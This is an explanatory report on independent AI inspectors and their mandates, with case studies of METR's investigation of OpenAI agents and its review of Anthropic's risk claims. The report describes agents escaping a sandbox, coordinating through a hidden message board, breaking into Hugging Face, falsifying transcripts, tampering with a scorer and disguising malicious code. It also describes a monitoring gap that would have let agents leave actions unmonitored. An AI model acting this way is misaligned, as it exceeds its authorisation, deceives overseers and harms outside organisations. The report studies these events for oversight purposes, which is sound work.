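# What independent AI inspectors may examine, publish and decide

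## What an AI inspector is and what a mandate contains

An AI inspector is a person or organisation from outside an AI company that examines the company's models or safety practices with access to its internal systems. The companies concerned are frontier developers, such as Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, which train the most capable general-purpose AI models. External evaluator is a broader term for anyone outside the developer who tests its models or examines its safety practices, including people who see only the finished product. An embedded evaluator has continuing access inside a developer, close to that of an employee. A mandate is the set of written or agreed terms that fixes what an evaluator may examine, see, publish and decide. It can be a contract, a public promise or a law.

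Until the summer of 2026, evaluators worked in what CNBC (2026) called a "relatively sleepy corner" of the industry. Then, according to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*, OpenAI's agents (AI systems that carry out tasks on their own) broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share models, and Anthropic disclosed that its Claude models had got out of test environments and into outside organisations' real systems. Both incidents were rogue behaviour, which means an AI system taking consequential actions that its developer did not authorise. By the end of September, the heads of both companies had promised to let outside evaluators in.

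### Who the evaluators are

Andrew Freedman estimates that the field consists of a few dozen organisations worldwide, according to NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe*. He runs Fathom, a nonprofit that has pushed for laws on independent verification of AI companies.

Most evaluators are nonprofits. The most prominent is Model Evaluation and Threat Research (METR), which studies whether developers are on track to lose control of their most advanced agents. It has fewer than 50 full-time staff, according to CNBC's reading of its website, and its income has jumped. It received $13.6 million in contributions in 2024. In August 2026 it announced around $71 million in commitments from the previous six months, but the two figures are not directly comparable because commitments are promises of money.

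METR takes no money from AI companies and refuses donations from employees of frontier developers. Its donors include foundations, individuals and the British government's AI Security Institute, and a small part of its income comes from a contract to advise the European AI Office. But developers give it significant free use of their models. NPR reported METR's disclosure that this free use and its work with unreleased models give it reasons to stay on good terms with the companies. METR also disclosed that some people on the project the disclosure covered had close personal relationships with AI company staff.

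Other research groups are more specialised. Apollo Research looks for signs that models covertly work against their developers, and SecureBio, a nonprofit, tests what models can do in biology. Redwood Research, also a nonprofit, works on the risk that humans lose control of AI systems.

Commercial evaluators range from start-ups to very large consultancies. Vals AI, which builds tests of how models perform in particular industries, grew from eight employees to roughly 30 during 2026 and announced a $40 million funding round in August. Accenture supplies Anthropic's first embedded evaluators through Faculty, its specialist AI business. Anthropic pays for that work directly, although it has said publicly that in the long term the money should come from pooled or government sources. The two companies already had a partnership to promote Anthropic's tools to businesses.

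Governments have evaluators too. OpenAI was among the first companies to sign voluntary agreements with Britain's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) and its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), according to OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI*. UK AISI also lists work by counterparts in Canada, France and Singapore. Under a voluntary agreement, a government institute needs the company's consent for access, just as METR does.

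That consent matters as much as money. Suresh Venkatasubramanian, a computer scientist at Brown University, asked in a CNBC interview whether an auditor would lose business after an unfavourable report. An unpaid evaluator faces a similar problem, because the company can refuse its next request for access. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher who now leads the nonprofit AI Futures Project, told NPR that the companies "have all the bargaining power", and that changing this would take legal mandates for outside evaluations.

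### Testing a model and examining a company

An external test works roughly like an exam. The evaluator gets access to the model, often shortly before release, gives it a series of questions or scenarios and analyses the responses. The results often appear in a system card, the report that a developer publishes with a new model, sometimes with little explanation of the method. Evaluators have little time for this work. SecureBio and OpenAI agreed on five business days for testing the Astra model before its release, but SecureBio got four. AEF-1, a standard that several evaluators have adopted voluntarily, states that an independent evaluation often needs 20 business days or more.

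More days of testing would not solve every problem. Alex Mallen of Redwood Research told NPR that it is difficult to draw conclusions from test results beyond the specific settings tested, and evaluators worry that models increasingly recognise tests and change their behaviour to pass them. A test also covers only what the evaluator chose to examine. METR's September 2026 assessment of Claude Opus 5.5 examined whether the model could accelerate AI research. Tom's Guide noted METR's statement that its summary did not assess the model's alignment, meaning whether its behaviour follows the goals and constraints its developer intended.

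*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) argues that model tests alone cannot settle whether a company is safe. On this account, risk comes from the interaction of software, computing hardware and company governance, and even a model used only inside the company can do harm. The paper proposes that auditors examine training processes, governance records and the allocation of computing power, and interview staff. It distinguishes evaluation, which measures or analyses the properties of a model or an organisation, from verification, which confirms whether a specific claim is true. It defines a frontier AI audit as one that does both, with deep and secure access to non-public information.

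For a review of a pilot risk report in 2025, Anthropic gave METR three kinds of evidence: existing internal materials, written answers to METR's questions, and interviews with key employees. A risk report is a developer's published argument, with evidence, about how dangerous its models are. Unlike a system card, which can simply list results, a risk report draws a conclusion from them that an evaluator can check.

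Inspectors can find some faults only if they have access to a company's internal systems. Between 21 July and 11 August 2026, one researcher from METR and one from Redwood worked at OpenAI with access to internal code, documentation and some technical staff. They found several new weaknesses in the system that monitors OpenAI's own agents, including one that agents could have used to keep hundreds of their actions unmonitored, according to CNA's *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review*. Questioning the finished model is very unlikely to have revealed this weakness, because it was in the software around the model. METR's *Progress Report* (2026) describes a broader study, for which METR had access to the most capable internal models at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. METR concluded that agents working inside AI companies could plausibly have started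 a small "rogue deployment", a group of agents that operates by itself without any human knowing, and that they plausibly had a motive to do so.

An inspector still depends a good deal on what the company chooses to show. Brundage and colleagues rank audits on four "AI Assurance Levels". Auditors rely more on information from the company at the lower levels, and could rule out significant deception by the company at the highest. Brundage and colleagues judged that the best practice at the start of 2026 was at level one and that levels three and four were not yet feasible.

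### The six parts of a mandate

Every mandate has to settle six matters, and the company usually decides any that the mandate does not cover. Most of the examples below come from 2026 arrangements.

- Subject matter: the questions an evaluator may pursue. Apollo Research is to examine four claims at OpenAI, one of them that training did not give models an incentive for subversion, according to the terms that thezvi, in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, quotes.
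- Access: what the evaluator may see and whom it may ask. Anthropic gave six METR researchers work laptops, office space and internal tools roughly comparable to those of its own risk assessment teams, according to UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access*.
- Period covered: the stretch of time under examination. METR and Redwood assessed OpenAI's monitoring system as it existed on and before 21 July, although OpenAI was expanding the system while they worked.
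- Who receives the findings: OpenAI got the full 61-page report on its monitoring system, and the public got a broad summary.
- Right to publish: METR may publish its assessments of Anthropic without the company's approval, though Anthropic can ask for removals in narrow categories such as customer data.
- Power to compel a remedy: what an evaluator can do if the company leaves a fault alone. A law might, for instance, forbid a release until an evaluator signs off. That would be a release veto, the power to stop a model from being released or to have it withdrawn.

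The published accounts of METR's and Apollo's work inside the two companies mention no power to force the companies to fix problems. After the monitoring exercise, OpenAI told METR and Redwood that it had patched all the vulnerabilities affecting its production safeguards. CNA reported that the evaluators had not verified the fixes.

A mandate that is generous on one matter may be restrictive on another. METR and Redwood described their access in that exercise as deep, but OpenAI kept the right to redact sensitive information, and the evaluators could not independently disclose what it had redacted. A company that announces "deep access" has therefore told the public about only one of the six matters.

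Mandates vary widely in subject matter. METR's first alignment assessment under its November 2026 agreement with OpenAI concerns misaligned behaviour in a single large training run, a narrower scope than METR had proposed. Brundage and colleagues would have auditors cover deliberate misuse, unintended behaviour, information security and "emergent social phenomena" such as addiction to AI. An inspector looking for agents that break into computers can mostly work from activity logs and test results, but one looking for addiction would probably have to study ordinary, lawful conversations between a model and its users and judge which of them are bad for people.

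### Three meanings of control over published claims

People who argue about inspectors often speak of control over what AI companies publish. The phrase can mean three quite different things.

Claim verification means checking whether the evidence supports what a developer has published about its models or safety practices. METR (2026) did this when it read an unredacted version of Anthropic's sabotage risk report for Claude Opus 4.6 and reviewed the company's case. OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) similarly describes outside assessments as a way to confirm, or add evidence to, claims about critical safety capabilities and mitigations. The evaluator gives an opinion, and the developer can leave its text unchanged even if an unfavourable opinion embarrasses it.

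Publication control is a developer's power to approve, delay or redact (remove passages from) what an evaluator publishes. This is separate from developers' redactions of their own reports. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, for example, drew on a version of Anthropic's report containing five passages that are missing from the public one. The degree of publication control varies. Anthropic could review and edit METR's summary on Opus 5.5, but METR approved the final wording. SecureBio lets developers point out confidential business information in its reports but does not let them redact results to hide unfavourable findings. However, UA.News, relaying TechCrunch, reported that SecureBio needs Anthropic's permission to publish the results of its narrow reviews at the company. If so, Anthropic could keep an unfavourable result private by refusing permission.

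Some redactions are clearly reasonable, since a public report on a model's skill in biology could help someone build a weapon. SecureBio itself withholds material of that kind. Outsiders have trouble telling a reasonable redaction from a self-serving one, so SecureBio commits to saying whether redactions materially affect its conclusions.

Content control is an inspector's or a government's power over what a developer may publish, or what its models may say, on lawful subjects. It is the reverse of publication control, because the developer is the one who has to change its words. It also goes well beyond claim verification, which lets an evaluator say publicly that a claim is unsupported. An inspector with content control can have the claim taken down or have a model trained to give a different answer. Each case in the following sections falls under one of these three meanings, and some depend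 on whether a mandate for claim verification could grow into content control.

Access alone does not distinguish the three. Suppose a developer called Harrow claims in a published risk report that its monitoring software reviewed 99 per cent of its agents' activity inside the company between January and March. An inspector has a Harrow laptop, the activity logs, the drafts of the risk report and permission to question staff. She counts the log entries and arrives at 91 per cent. An engineer explains that one group of computers had no monitoring. When the inspector writes that the published figure is wrong, she is doing claim verification.

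Harrow's lawyers read her draft and strike out the passage about the unmonitored computers because they say it would help an attacker. They may be right, but removing the passage is still publication control.

Suppose that the government passes a law under which Harrow needs the inspector's approval before it publishes a report or releases a model. The drafts on her laptop include a chapter against a proposed tax on data centres, and the logs include the model's answers to questions about an election. If the law lets her withhold approval until Harrow drops the chapter or retrains the model to answer differently, she has content control without needing any more files. To prevent this, the mandate would have to limit the subject matter she may address and her power to compel a remedy. A limit on her access would not have prevented it unless it were so tight that she could not have checked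 the 99 per cent figure either.

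## METR at OpenAI: investigating the agents that attacked Hugging Face

The investigation of the attack on Hugging Face in July 2026 is the clearest example so far of inspectors looking only for rogue behaviour. Two METR employees and a researcher from Redwood spent six days at OpenAI trying to work out what the company's agents had done, and why. Their work overlapped with the separate review of OpenAI's monitoring system.

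### The attack

OpenAI was testing how well its models could break into software. The test, called ExploitGym, gives an agent a target program and identifies a weakness in it. The agent has to use that weakness to retrieve a "flag", a piece of data that proves it got in. OpenAI had switched off the safeguards that normally stop its models from hacking, to measure the models' full ability. It ran each agent in a sandbox, a computing environment that was supposed to separate the agent from the internet and from other agents.

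Many of the tasks were impossible, which the test's developers had not intended. They estimate that 30 to 40 per cent of the target programs cannot be broken into through the named weakness. Agents with impossible tasks started looking for ways to cheat. Some found that they could leave messages for one another in the internal store from which they downloaded software, and they reached the internet through the same store. There they found login credentials for Hugging Face that were already publicly exposed.

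Between 11 and 13 July, the agents used these credentials, along with weaknesses in Hugging Face's systems, to break into parts of the company's infrastructure. According to OpenAI's technical report, the agents downloaded four private code repositories and gained administrator access to some of Hugging Face's computing systems. Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion on 16 July. OpenAI linked it to its own agents on 20 July and said so publicly the next day.

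### The terms

METR and OpenAI agreed the terms on 29 July. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) includes them with the findings. Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra work for METR, and Ryan Greenblatt is Redwood's chief scientist. The plan was for a single two-day visit, but OpenAI invited the three back on 5 and 6 August, and again on 15 and 16 August.

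OpenAI did not pay them. It did give them free use of its models for the analysis, worth about $400,000 by their estimate.

The agreement listed seven questions. The first six were which models took part, what instructions the agents had, what they did and in what order, how they reasoned, whether they concealed their actions, and whether they worked together. The seventh, requested by OpenAI, was whether ExploitGym itself had contributed to the misbehaviour. Everything else was out of scope, including how well OpenAI's safeguards had worked, how far the agents had got into its systems and whether its response was adequate.

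The investigators could read transcripts of the agents' actions and chains of thought (the reasoning a model writes out as it works), read the messages that agents had left for one another, and question staff. They could not search OpenAI's infrastructure themselves, so they had to ask for any further records. They also could not run the model behind most of the attack, because OpenAI had deactivated and encrypted it after the incident. OpenAI told them that its own researchers could not use it either.

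The investigation's scope was 26 June to 13 July, but almost all the transcripts dated from 7 July or later, and Fortune (2026) gave the scope as 7 to 13 July. OpenAI's timeline runs from 8 May to 20 July, so the investigators studied about one week of an episode that lasted more than two months.

OpenAI also had a great deal of control over what was published. The investigators could describe the scope and terms in outline, but OpenAI could remove any other non-public information. Their private report to the company quoted more than 100 passages of raw chain of thought. OpenAI allowed 30 in the public version, so the investigators paraphrased others. OpenAI removed some details of how it had trained and used the main model. The investigators' one protection against misleading cuts was a statement at the top of the report on whether OpenAI had removed anything important. They wrote that it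 had not, apart from the cuts noted in the text.

The investigators read records of a hacking test, not customers' conversations. None of the seven questions concerned what OpenAI publishes or what its models tell ordinary users. Verifying OpenAI's claims, including those in its technical report, was outside the investigators' mandate, and they did not see the report before it came out.

### How the investigators worked

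The investigators first had to find out whether they had the right records. OpenAI initially gave them about 80 transcripts it had selected. During the first visit, it added about 200 more and the contents of the message board. The board held 1.2 million entries because agents had cut files into hundreds or thousands of pieces to post them. When reassembled, the entries came to about 63,000 messages and 6,000 files.

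On the second visit the investigators picked 100 messages at random and looked for the agents that wrote them. Fifteen of the messages concerned the attack, and only three of those came from agents whose transcripts the investigators had. OpenAI repeated the test with a larger sample and concluded that the transcripts covered roughly 30 per cent of the relevant activity. It then supplied 1,196 transcripts, found with a simple search for agents that had used the board. Allowing for overlap, this brought the total to about 1,300. When the investigators ran their test again, they traced 93 of 100 messages to the exact action that produced them and believed that six more came from agents in the set.

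The transcripts did not give the time of each action. The investigators estimated it from moments when an agent saw the time, for instance by asking its computer for the date. They tested the method by hiding about 139,000 known times and predicting them from the others, and the median error was 12 seconds. The estimates let them establish the order of events, although some could be off by hours where few known times were nearby.

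Many transcripts were millions of tokens long (a token is a word or part of a word), so the three investigators could not have read them in six days. They gave most of the reading to GPT-5.6 Sol, a publicly available OpenAI model. It went through the transcripts twelve times, looking each time for one kind of behaviour, such as deceiving humans or trying to alert them. It picked out relevant entries and rated each from 1 to 5 for importance. Other AI agents then read the highest-rated entries and a random sample of the rest, and wrote up their conclusions. The agents produced well over a thousand pages, so the investigators could check only some of the output.

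They also asked nine OpenAI researchers in some depth what they thought of the agents' behaviour and how OpenAI had put the data together.

The investigators submitted a first draft on 1 August and expanded it after each further visit. OpenAI sent comments or redactions four times. Wijk and colleagues published their report on 26 August, the same day OpenAI published its own.

### What they found

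About 1,200 agents used the message board, posting more than 70,000 messages and files between 8 and 13 July. Roughly 700 of them (58 per cent) joined the attack. Earlier accounts had suggested that only one or two agents were responsible, according to the Washington Examiner's *Roughly 700 OpenAI agents attacked Hugging Face in hacking incident* (2026). Of the 533 agents that had been on the board for at least four hours before the attack started, more than 90 per cent joined. About 95 per cent of the agents involved ran on an experimental research model that OpenAI never intended to release, and the rest ran on GPT-5.6 Sol.

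The agents' motive was odder than people had thought. Fortune (2026) reported in July that they had been looking for test answers in Hugging Face's datasets. But within hours of setting up the board, agents had worked out how to calculate the correct flag for any task. They did not simply submit it, because they had read the paper describing ExploitGym and expected an automated scorer to check their transcripts and fail any agent that had got its flag without using the named weakness.

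As far as the investigators could tell, OpenAI had never set up such a check, and the agents could have passed by submitting the calculated flags. Instead, they spent days trying to get around it. Some built easier versions of the target programs and tried to swap them in. Others tried to falsify their transcripts or tamper with the scorer. The attack on Hugging Face grew out of these efforts, mainly because agents hoped to find clues there about how the scorer worked.

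The investigators had an AI agent classify the reasons given by 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour. An agent could have more than one reason.

| Reason for joining the attack | Agents out of 100 |
|---|---|
| Information about the scorer, or access to it | 97 |
| A solution to the task, or records of other attempts | 89 |
| Shared infrastructure or credentials | 66 |
| Opportunistic exploration | 44 |
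| An assignment from another agent | 25 |
| Resetting the target program | 25 |
| Helping other agents | 21 |

The gap between the top two reasons is small, and the investigators did not have time to check the classifications carefully. But when the AI agent classifying the motives had to choose a main one, it chose the scorer in about 60 per cent of cases and solutions or records in about 30 per cent. Many agents were also already confident that their tasks were impossible, so they had no legitimate solution to look for, which supports the investigators' account. The difference matters for prevention because a company could lock away every answer and still have agents breaking into systems to learn how it grades them.

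Agents put surprising effort into helping one another. One coordinator sent out hundreds of assignments, and some agents recruited others to run experiments that would probably ruin the recruits' chances of passing. Recruiters looked for agents that had nearly used up their computing budgets, or that had already seen a calculated flag and so expected to fail anyway.

Many agents recognised in their reasoning that the attack was outside their task, but this rarely stopped them. One wrote, "The user only authorizes target server, not HF infra." One agent refused to take part, and another vetoed a plan to email a researcher for access to a dataset because it considered this social engineering, meaning manipulating a person to get access. The AI readers found between three and six agents that considered alerting a human, but none did.

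At least 96 transcripts, about 7 per cent, contained falsified records of an agent's commands. At first agents could only add forged text to a command's real output. On 11 July they found ways to suppress the real output, and then to run a different command from the one the transcript showed. All the cases the investigators found were small, obvious tests, and the agents' stated aim was to fool the scorer. Attempts to deceive people seemed much rarer. In one of the clearest, an agent submitted malicious code to Hugging Face and described it as "diagnostics".

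### The problem with the AI readers

The finding about deceiving people is also among the hardest to trust. Wijk and colleagues found that GPT-5.6 Sol often accepted the point of view of the agent it was reading about. Its summary of the malicious code case did not make clear that the agent had been deceptive. The investigators asked a second AI agent to review the case, and it suggested that the first summary had, if anything, been too harsh, because the attacking agent had obtained approval from other agents on the board.

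The readers also missed falsification. An early search for deception did not find the falsified records. The investigators found them only on their third visit, while following up on the results of that search, and then added a search for tampering. The new search found many more cases but missed falsification by the agent that had started the message board.

GPT-5.6 Sol had also taken part in the attack. The investigators saw no sign that it lied to them, but they were not confident they would have noticed a lie.

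These weaknesses affect some numbers more than others. The message count comes mostly from searching for fixed patterns of text, so bias in the agents' favor could hardly distort it. The figure of 700 attackers depends on GPT-5.6 Sol's classification, but breaking into a company leaves fairly concrete traces. Whether an agent meant to mislead a human is a matter of interpretation, and there the bias would tend to make the agents look more honest than they were. The investigators warned that it could also have made the agents' teamwork look more impressive.

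### What each report disclosed

OpenAI's technical report is 37 pages long and the investigators' report, by Wijk and colleagues, is 91, by Fortune's count. The investigators' report is mostly about the agents, and is the only one that explains how they divided up the work, why they joined the attack and how they falsified records. OpenAI's report covers a longer period and gives far more detail on how the agents got into each system and what the company did afterwards.

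It also contains most of the embarrassing details of OpenAI's own conduct. Agents first used the software store as a message board in May, leaving notes there for one another. By 26 May some had used the store to reach the internet, and around the same time an internal team noticed activity on the message board. On 27 June a security tool raised an alert. Staff traced it to an ExploitGym run that was using the message board, and the on-call team advised that there was no need to stop the run.

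In early July the agents' activity crashed the store, and responders found that agents had gained administrator control over it. OpenAI replaced the store, blocked the weakness and restarted its hacking tests on 7 July. Agents set up a new board the next day. According to OpenAI, the leaders responsible for incident response had not understood how significant the earlier communication was. According to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026), the report showed that the company had missed or failed to act on several warning signs.

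The report also covers events after the attack. On 19 July, agents gained administrator control of a computing cluster inside OpenAI, which set off the alert that finally led the company to investigate.

The two reports don't fully agree. Both describe an agent finding Hugging Face credentials on 10 July and posting them to the board. The investigators counted two working credentials and OpenAI counted 14, perhaps because they counted different things, but nobody had the job of reconciling the two accounts. The reports also differ in emphasis on motive. OpenAI's account of the break-in says agents inferred that Hugging Face might hold "models, datasets, and solutions" relevant to their tasks, and it puts less emphasis on the scorer than the investigators' report does.

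OpenAI wrote that it had worked with advisers, including the cybersecurity company CrowdStrike, to validate its understanding of the incident. But CrowdStrike was also one of the experts retained to assist OpenAI's outside lawyers, so it was not in the same position as an unpaid investigator who publishes a separate report.

### Did OpenAI decide what the inspectors could find?

Some readers objected that the investigation should not be called independent because OpenAI chose the dates, controlled the records and could cut the text. They are right on some of these points, but their case is weaker on the others.

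OpenAI told the investigators that it had started the period on 26 June because a model first gained administrator access to the software store that day, and ended it on 13 July because the last meaningful attack on Hugging Face took place then. Hugging Face's account and the transcripts support the end date, but the investigators had no mandate to check the start date. The dates are sensible for a study of the attack on Hugging Face, but a study of rogue behaviour at OpenAI would also need to cover the weeks in which the agents' habits developed and the agents' move into OpenAI's own cluster.

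The choice of questions looks better for OpenAI at first, because six of the seven closely resembled questions in METR's own proposal for investigating incidents, published on 28 July, the day before the agreement. The proposal calls for AI companies to log incidents systematically and investigate the most serious ones in depth. According to The Decoder, these investigations would examine what "motives" lay behind the misbehaviour and how training and deployment had produced them, and independent researchers would run or at least review the work.

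But the agreement left out three of METR's topics: whether the behaviour belonged to a broader pattern, whether the agents would have done something worse in other circumstances, and how the behaviour had arisen in training and could be corrected. Of all the topics, these bear most directly on OpenAI's other models and on how it trains them.

OpenAI was fairly cooperative in giving the investigators access to records. On 3 August they sent it a detailed request for broader data, but said they could proceed without it if they described the gaps. OpenAI chose to proceed without it because collecting the data would take too long, but produced a much fuller set after the investigators' test showed how much was missing. It also let them process ten times as much text per minute on the third visit as it had at the start. All this was OpenAI's choice. If it had declined to invite them back, the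 falsified records might never have appeared in the report, and the investigators could have done little except say that their evidence was incomplete.

OpenAI's influence on the wording is harder to measure. The investigators changed the report's structure, emphasis and tone in response to OpenAI's comments. They also acknowledged that METR's need to stay on good terms with AI companies affected some of their judgement calls in drafting and editing, as did their worry about discouraging companies from inviting outsiders in after future incidents. They still stood by their substantive conclusions and called the exercise an excellent precedent.

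That admission is a reason to be careful with the report's tone and its praise of OpenAI. It is a weaker reason to doubt the main findings, several of which were bad for the company. OpenAI let the investigators publish that about 700 of its agents had attacked another business and that none had tried to warn a human. The objection applies most strongly to what the investigation left out, which Greenblatt (2026) listed prominently in his short summary of the report.

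### What more access or more time could have settled

The biggest open question is where the behaviour came from. OpenAI wrote that the research model's agents had been in training during the weeks when the earlier message board and the route to the internet were available, so they may have learned then that looking for other agents and getting online were useful. Impossible tasks alone could also have produced much of the behaviour. An OpenAI researcher suggested to the investigators that the agents may have learned to cooperate because OpenAI trained them to do so in certain cases.

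Training records from May and June and a working copy of the model would each have helped to distinguish between these explanations. Investigators could have given the copy only solvable tasks, in a properly sealed environment, and checked whether it still looked for a message board. They could have compared it with a version saved before the first board appeared. They could also have tested whether its agents would go further than they did in July, for example by deleting another company's data.

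Transcripts from a longer period would have made the existing evidence more reliable. OpenAI copied the contents of the message board on 20 July, a day after agents had gained control of the cluster that ran the software store. The agents could have deleted or changed messages by then. The investigators thought this unlikely, but they could not rule it out because they had no transcripts from the break-in at OpenAI. Those transcripts would also have shown whether any agent eventually managed to rewrite its own past record, which many had tried and failed to do by 13 July.

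With access to OpenAI's system logs, the investigators might have learned why the attack faded. At about 01:30 on 12 July, a large share of the agents on the board stopped at the same moment, including all the main coordinators of the attack. The investigators suspected that some outside process had shut them down but did not know which one. Hugging Face did not lock out the remaining agents until the following day. If the shutdown was an accident, OpenAI and Hugging Face were lucky, and nobody knows how much further the agents would have gone.

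Investigators with a mandate to examine OpenAI's response could have asked the on-call staff why they let the ExploitGym run continue on 27 June, two weeks before the attack. They could also have asked who knew about the message board when the tests restarted on 7 July, and whether anyone had the authority to prevent the restart.

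## METR at Anthropic: checking the company's published risk claims

METR compared Anthropic's published claims with the evidence behind them, which it had no mandate to do at OpenAI. In May 2026 it published a review of part of Anthropic's February risk report. In November it reviewed the same part of the August report and published a long study of how fast Anthropic was improving its models. Because this was claim verification, Anthropic did not have to change its text.

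### Anthropic's argument in February

METR reviewed the part on automated research and development (R&D). The worry is that AI systems could take over much of the work of building better AI or developing weapons, and that extreme capabilities could then appear suddenly. Anthropic concluded that the risk of this kind of catastrophe from Claude Opus 4.6, or any less capable Anthropic model, was very low.

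METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* describes Anthropic's argument that Opus 4.6 could not automate AI research because it could not easily do the job of an entry-level researcher at the company. Anthropic treated AI research as an early indicator for other sciences because it understood that field best. Anthropic reasoned that if the model could not automate AI research, it was unlikely to automate anything more dangerous.

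The evidence that Opus 4.6 could not do an entry-level researcher's job was thin. Most of Anthropic's tests of how well its models work on their own had become too easy to be very informative, so the company relied mainly on a survey of 16 employees. The most important question was whether Opus 4.6 could replace an entry-level researcher within three months, given modest improvements to the software around it. Anthropic reported that none of the participants believed it could.

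METR started its review on 6 March, when Anthropic sent a small METR team a private supplement to the report. The supplement contained the survey questions, an internal review of the report and some results from Anthropic's monitoring for signs of faster progress. METR sent Anthropic a list of disagreements on 25 March and a draft on 14 April.

### Why METR accepted the conclusion but not the argument

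METR agreed that the risk was very low, but said the report did not adequately support that conclusion. It agreed largely because of evidence from outside the report. METR had tested Opus 4.6 itself, and the public had used the model for months without anyone credibly reporting that it had automated a dangerous field of science. Without that evidence, METR wrote, it would probably have asked Anthropic for much more information and might have disagreed with the conclusion.

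One objection was that Anthropic had chosen the wrong threshold. It had tried to rule out full automation of research, but AI could speed up research enormously without doing all of it. METR gave the example of a company where AI systems do all the engineering, run the experiments and analyse the results, while people only choose the overall direction. Such a company might well face the dangers Anthropic was worried about.

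METR also wanted an argument for treating AI research as an early indicator. It thought Anthropic was probably right, but Anthropic's report did not compare AI's progress in different sciences. METR did not investigate this itself because it lacked expertise in fields such as biological weapons and cybersecurity.

METR rated these issues "significant", meaning that they created real uncertainty but did not overturn the report's conclusion. It never used its most serious rating, "critical". Most of its detailed criticism was about the survey.

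### What sixteen answers can show

A small survey leaves a lot of room for error even when everyone agrees. Suppose a company picks n employees at random from a large staff and all of them answer no to a question. If the share of the whole staff who would answer yes is p, the chance of this result is (1 − p)^n. The 95 per cent upper bound on p is the largest value for which that chance is still at least 5 per cent, which is 1 − 0.05^(1/n). For 16 people the bound is 17 per cent, so about one in six of the whole staff could answer yes even though all 16 people surveyed answered no.

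Five of the 16 people in Anthropic's survey initially gave an answer other than "unlikely". Anthropic contacted them and wrote that they had been thinking of an easier or different threshold, or had become more pessimistic about the model on reflection. Four then settled on "unlikely". The fifth never answered the question directly, but Anthropic counted this person as "unlikely" too. The bound depends heavily on how one counts these five.

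| How to count the answers | Answers other than "unlikely" | 95% upper bound on the share of staff who would not say "unlikely" |
|---|---|---|
| As Anthropic first reported them | 0 of 16 | 17% |
| Without the person who never answered directly | 0 of 15 | 18% |
| With that person as a dissenter | 1 of 16 | 26% |
| Everybody's first answer | 5 of 16 | 55% |

The short formula applies only when nobody dissented, so it gives only the top two rows. The other two rows come from the same reasoning, with one or five dissenters allowed.

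All four numbers measure opinion among Anthropic employees, not the probability that the model can do the job. The lowest answer on the form was "Unlikely within 3 mo (<50% chance)", so sixteen people who each put the chance at 40 per cent would have ticked the same box as sixteen who put it at 1 per cent. A bigger survey would not have fixed this. If 1,000 employees had all ticked that box, the upper bound on dissent would fall to 0.3 per cent, but they might all still have put the chance at 40 per cent. METR recommended adding an option such as "very unlikely" (below 1 per cent) or letting people write in any percentage.

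The bound also assumes that the survey did not push people towards an answer. Staff could see from its title and opening line that Anthropic would use it to decide whether the model had reached ASL-4, a higher level on the company's scale of dangerous capability. The heading above the main question referred to capabilities "that we don't expect to see". Anthropic also followed up only with people whose answers implied more risk, so it would not have contacted an employee who misread the question and understated the risk. METR saw no sign that the follow-ups had put strong pressure on anyone, but it had read only summaries of them.

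METR would have been sceptical even of a neutral survey, because its randomised trials of how AI affects programmers' productivity had made it doubt that people judge such effects accurately.

### How METR measured the pace of development

METR's next study, *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), examined the speed-up that AI brings before it can do the whole job, which the February argument had left out. METR staff worked at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October for the study. Their combined time equaled that of about two and a half full-time people, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026).

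The team saw test scores for unreleased models, figures on computing power and headcount, counts of the code staff produced, spending on AI agents, and internal surveys. It also interviewed about 15 key staff on agreed topics, which excluded the most sensitive ones. Anthropic withheld relevant information in a few cases, according to METR's account, which thezvi quotes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*.

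METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. The estimate applies to "well-specified tasks", whose results a computer program or a language model can grade. METR was not very sure of the number and would not have been surprised by a factor of 1.3 or 3. Its staff disagreed about the estimate, though most of those on the project accepted it.

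The main measurement behind it uses Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines a model's results on many tests into a single score. METR found that Anthropic's scores had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as they had before, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8.

That interval makes the result look more certain than it is. Bot Mutiny reported that other methods of analysis gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9, and that including models from all developers gave 1.4. To explain the lower figure for all developers, METR suggested that Anthropic's earlier scores may have understated its progress, which would exaggerate the change since, or that Anthropic may tune its models to tests less than other developers do.

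The result also depends on models that nobody outside Anthropic can test. These include three unreleased models that Anthropic finished training between July and October, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* As thezvi noted, adding recent internal models raised the estimate to 1.9 from about 1.7, the figure in an earlier Anthropic system card.

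One reason to take the finding seriously is that METR's team had thought a large acceleration unlikely before it saw the data, because progress usually gets harder as the easy improvements run out.

### How much of it was due to AI

METR was confident that faster growth in computing power for training did not by itself explain why Anthropic had sped up. It guessed that AI accounted for most of the current acceleration, perhaps 80 per cent. Other causes probably mattered a good deal in late 2025.

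Some of the evidence for this came from informal Slack polls of Anthropic's staff. Those who used the most capable internal model said, on average, that they were about 12 times as productive as they would have been without AI. That was double what staff had reported a few months earlier with Claude Mythos 5, according to the Indian Express. METR called such self-reports hard to interpret, in line with its doubts about the February survey.

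A twelvefold gain in productivity would be hard to reconcile with models that improve only twice as fast, unless much of the extra work does not lead to progress. Staff may exaggerate the gain, or they may be right about their own tasks but still have to wait for computing power to run experiments.

Thomas Kwa, a researcher at METR, tried to avoid relying on self-reports by measuring code output instead (Kwa 2026). He started from Anthropic's statement that its contributors merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021–2024. All the economic models he tried implied that AI coding tools alone had more than doubled a researcher's output. But he assumed that the new code was as good and as concise as the old, and noted that some of his colleagues disagreed with him. His estimate also covers only a single researcher's output, which can double without doubling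 the pace of the whole company.

### What Anthropic redacted

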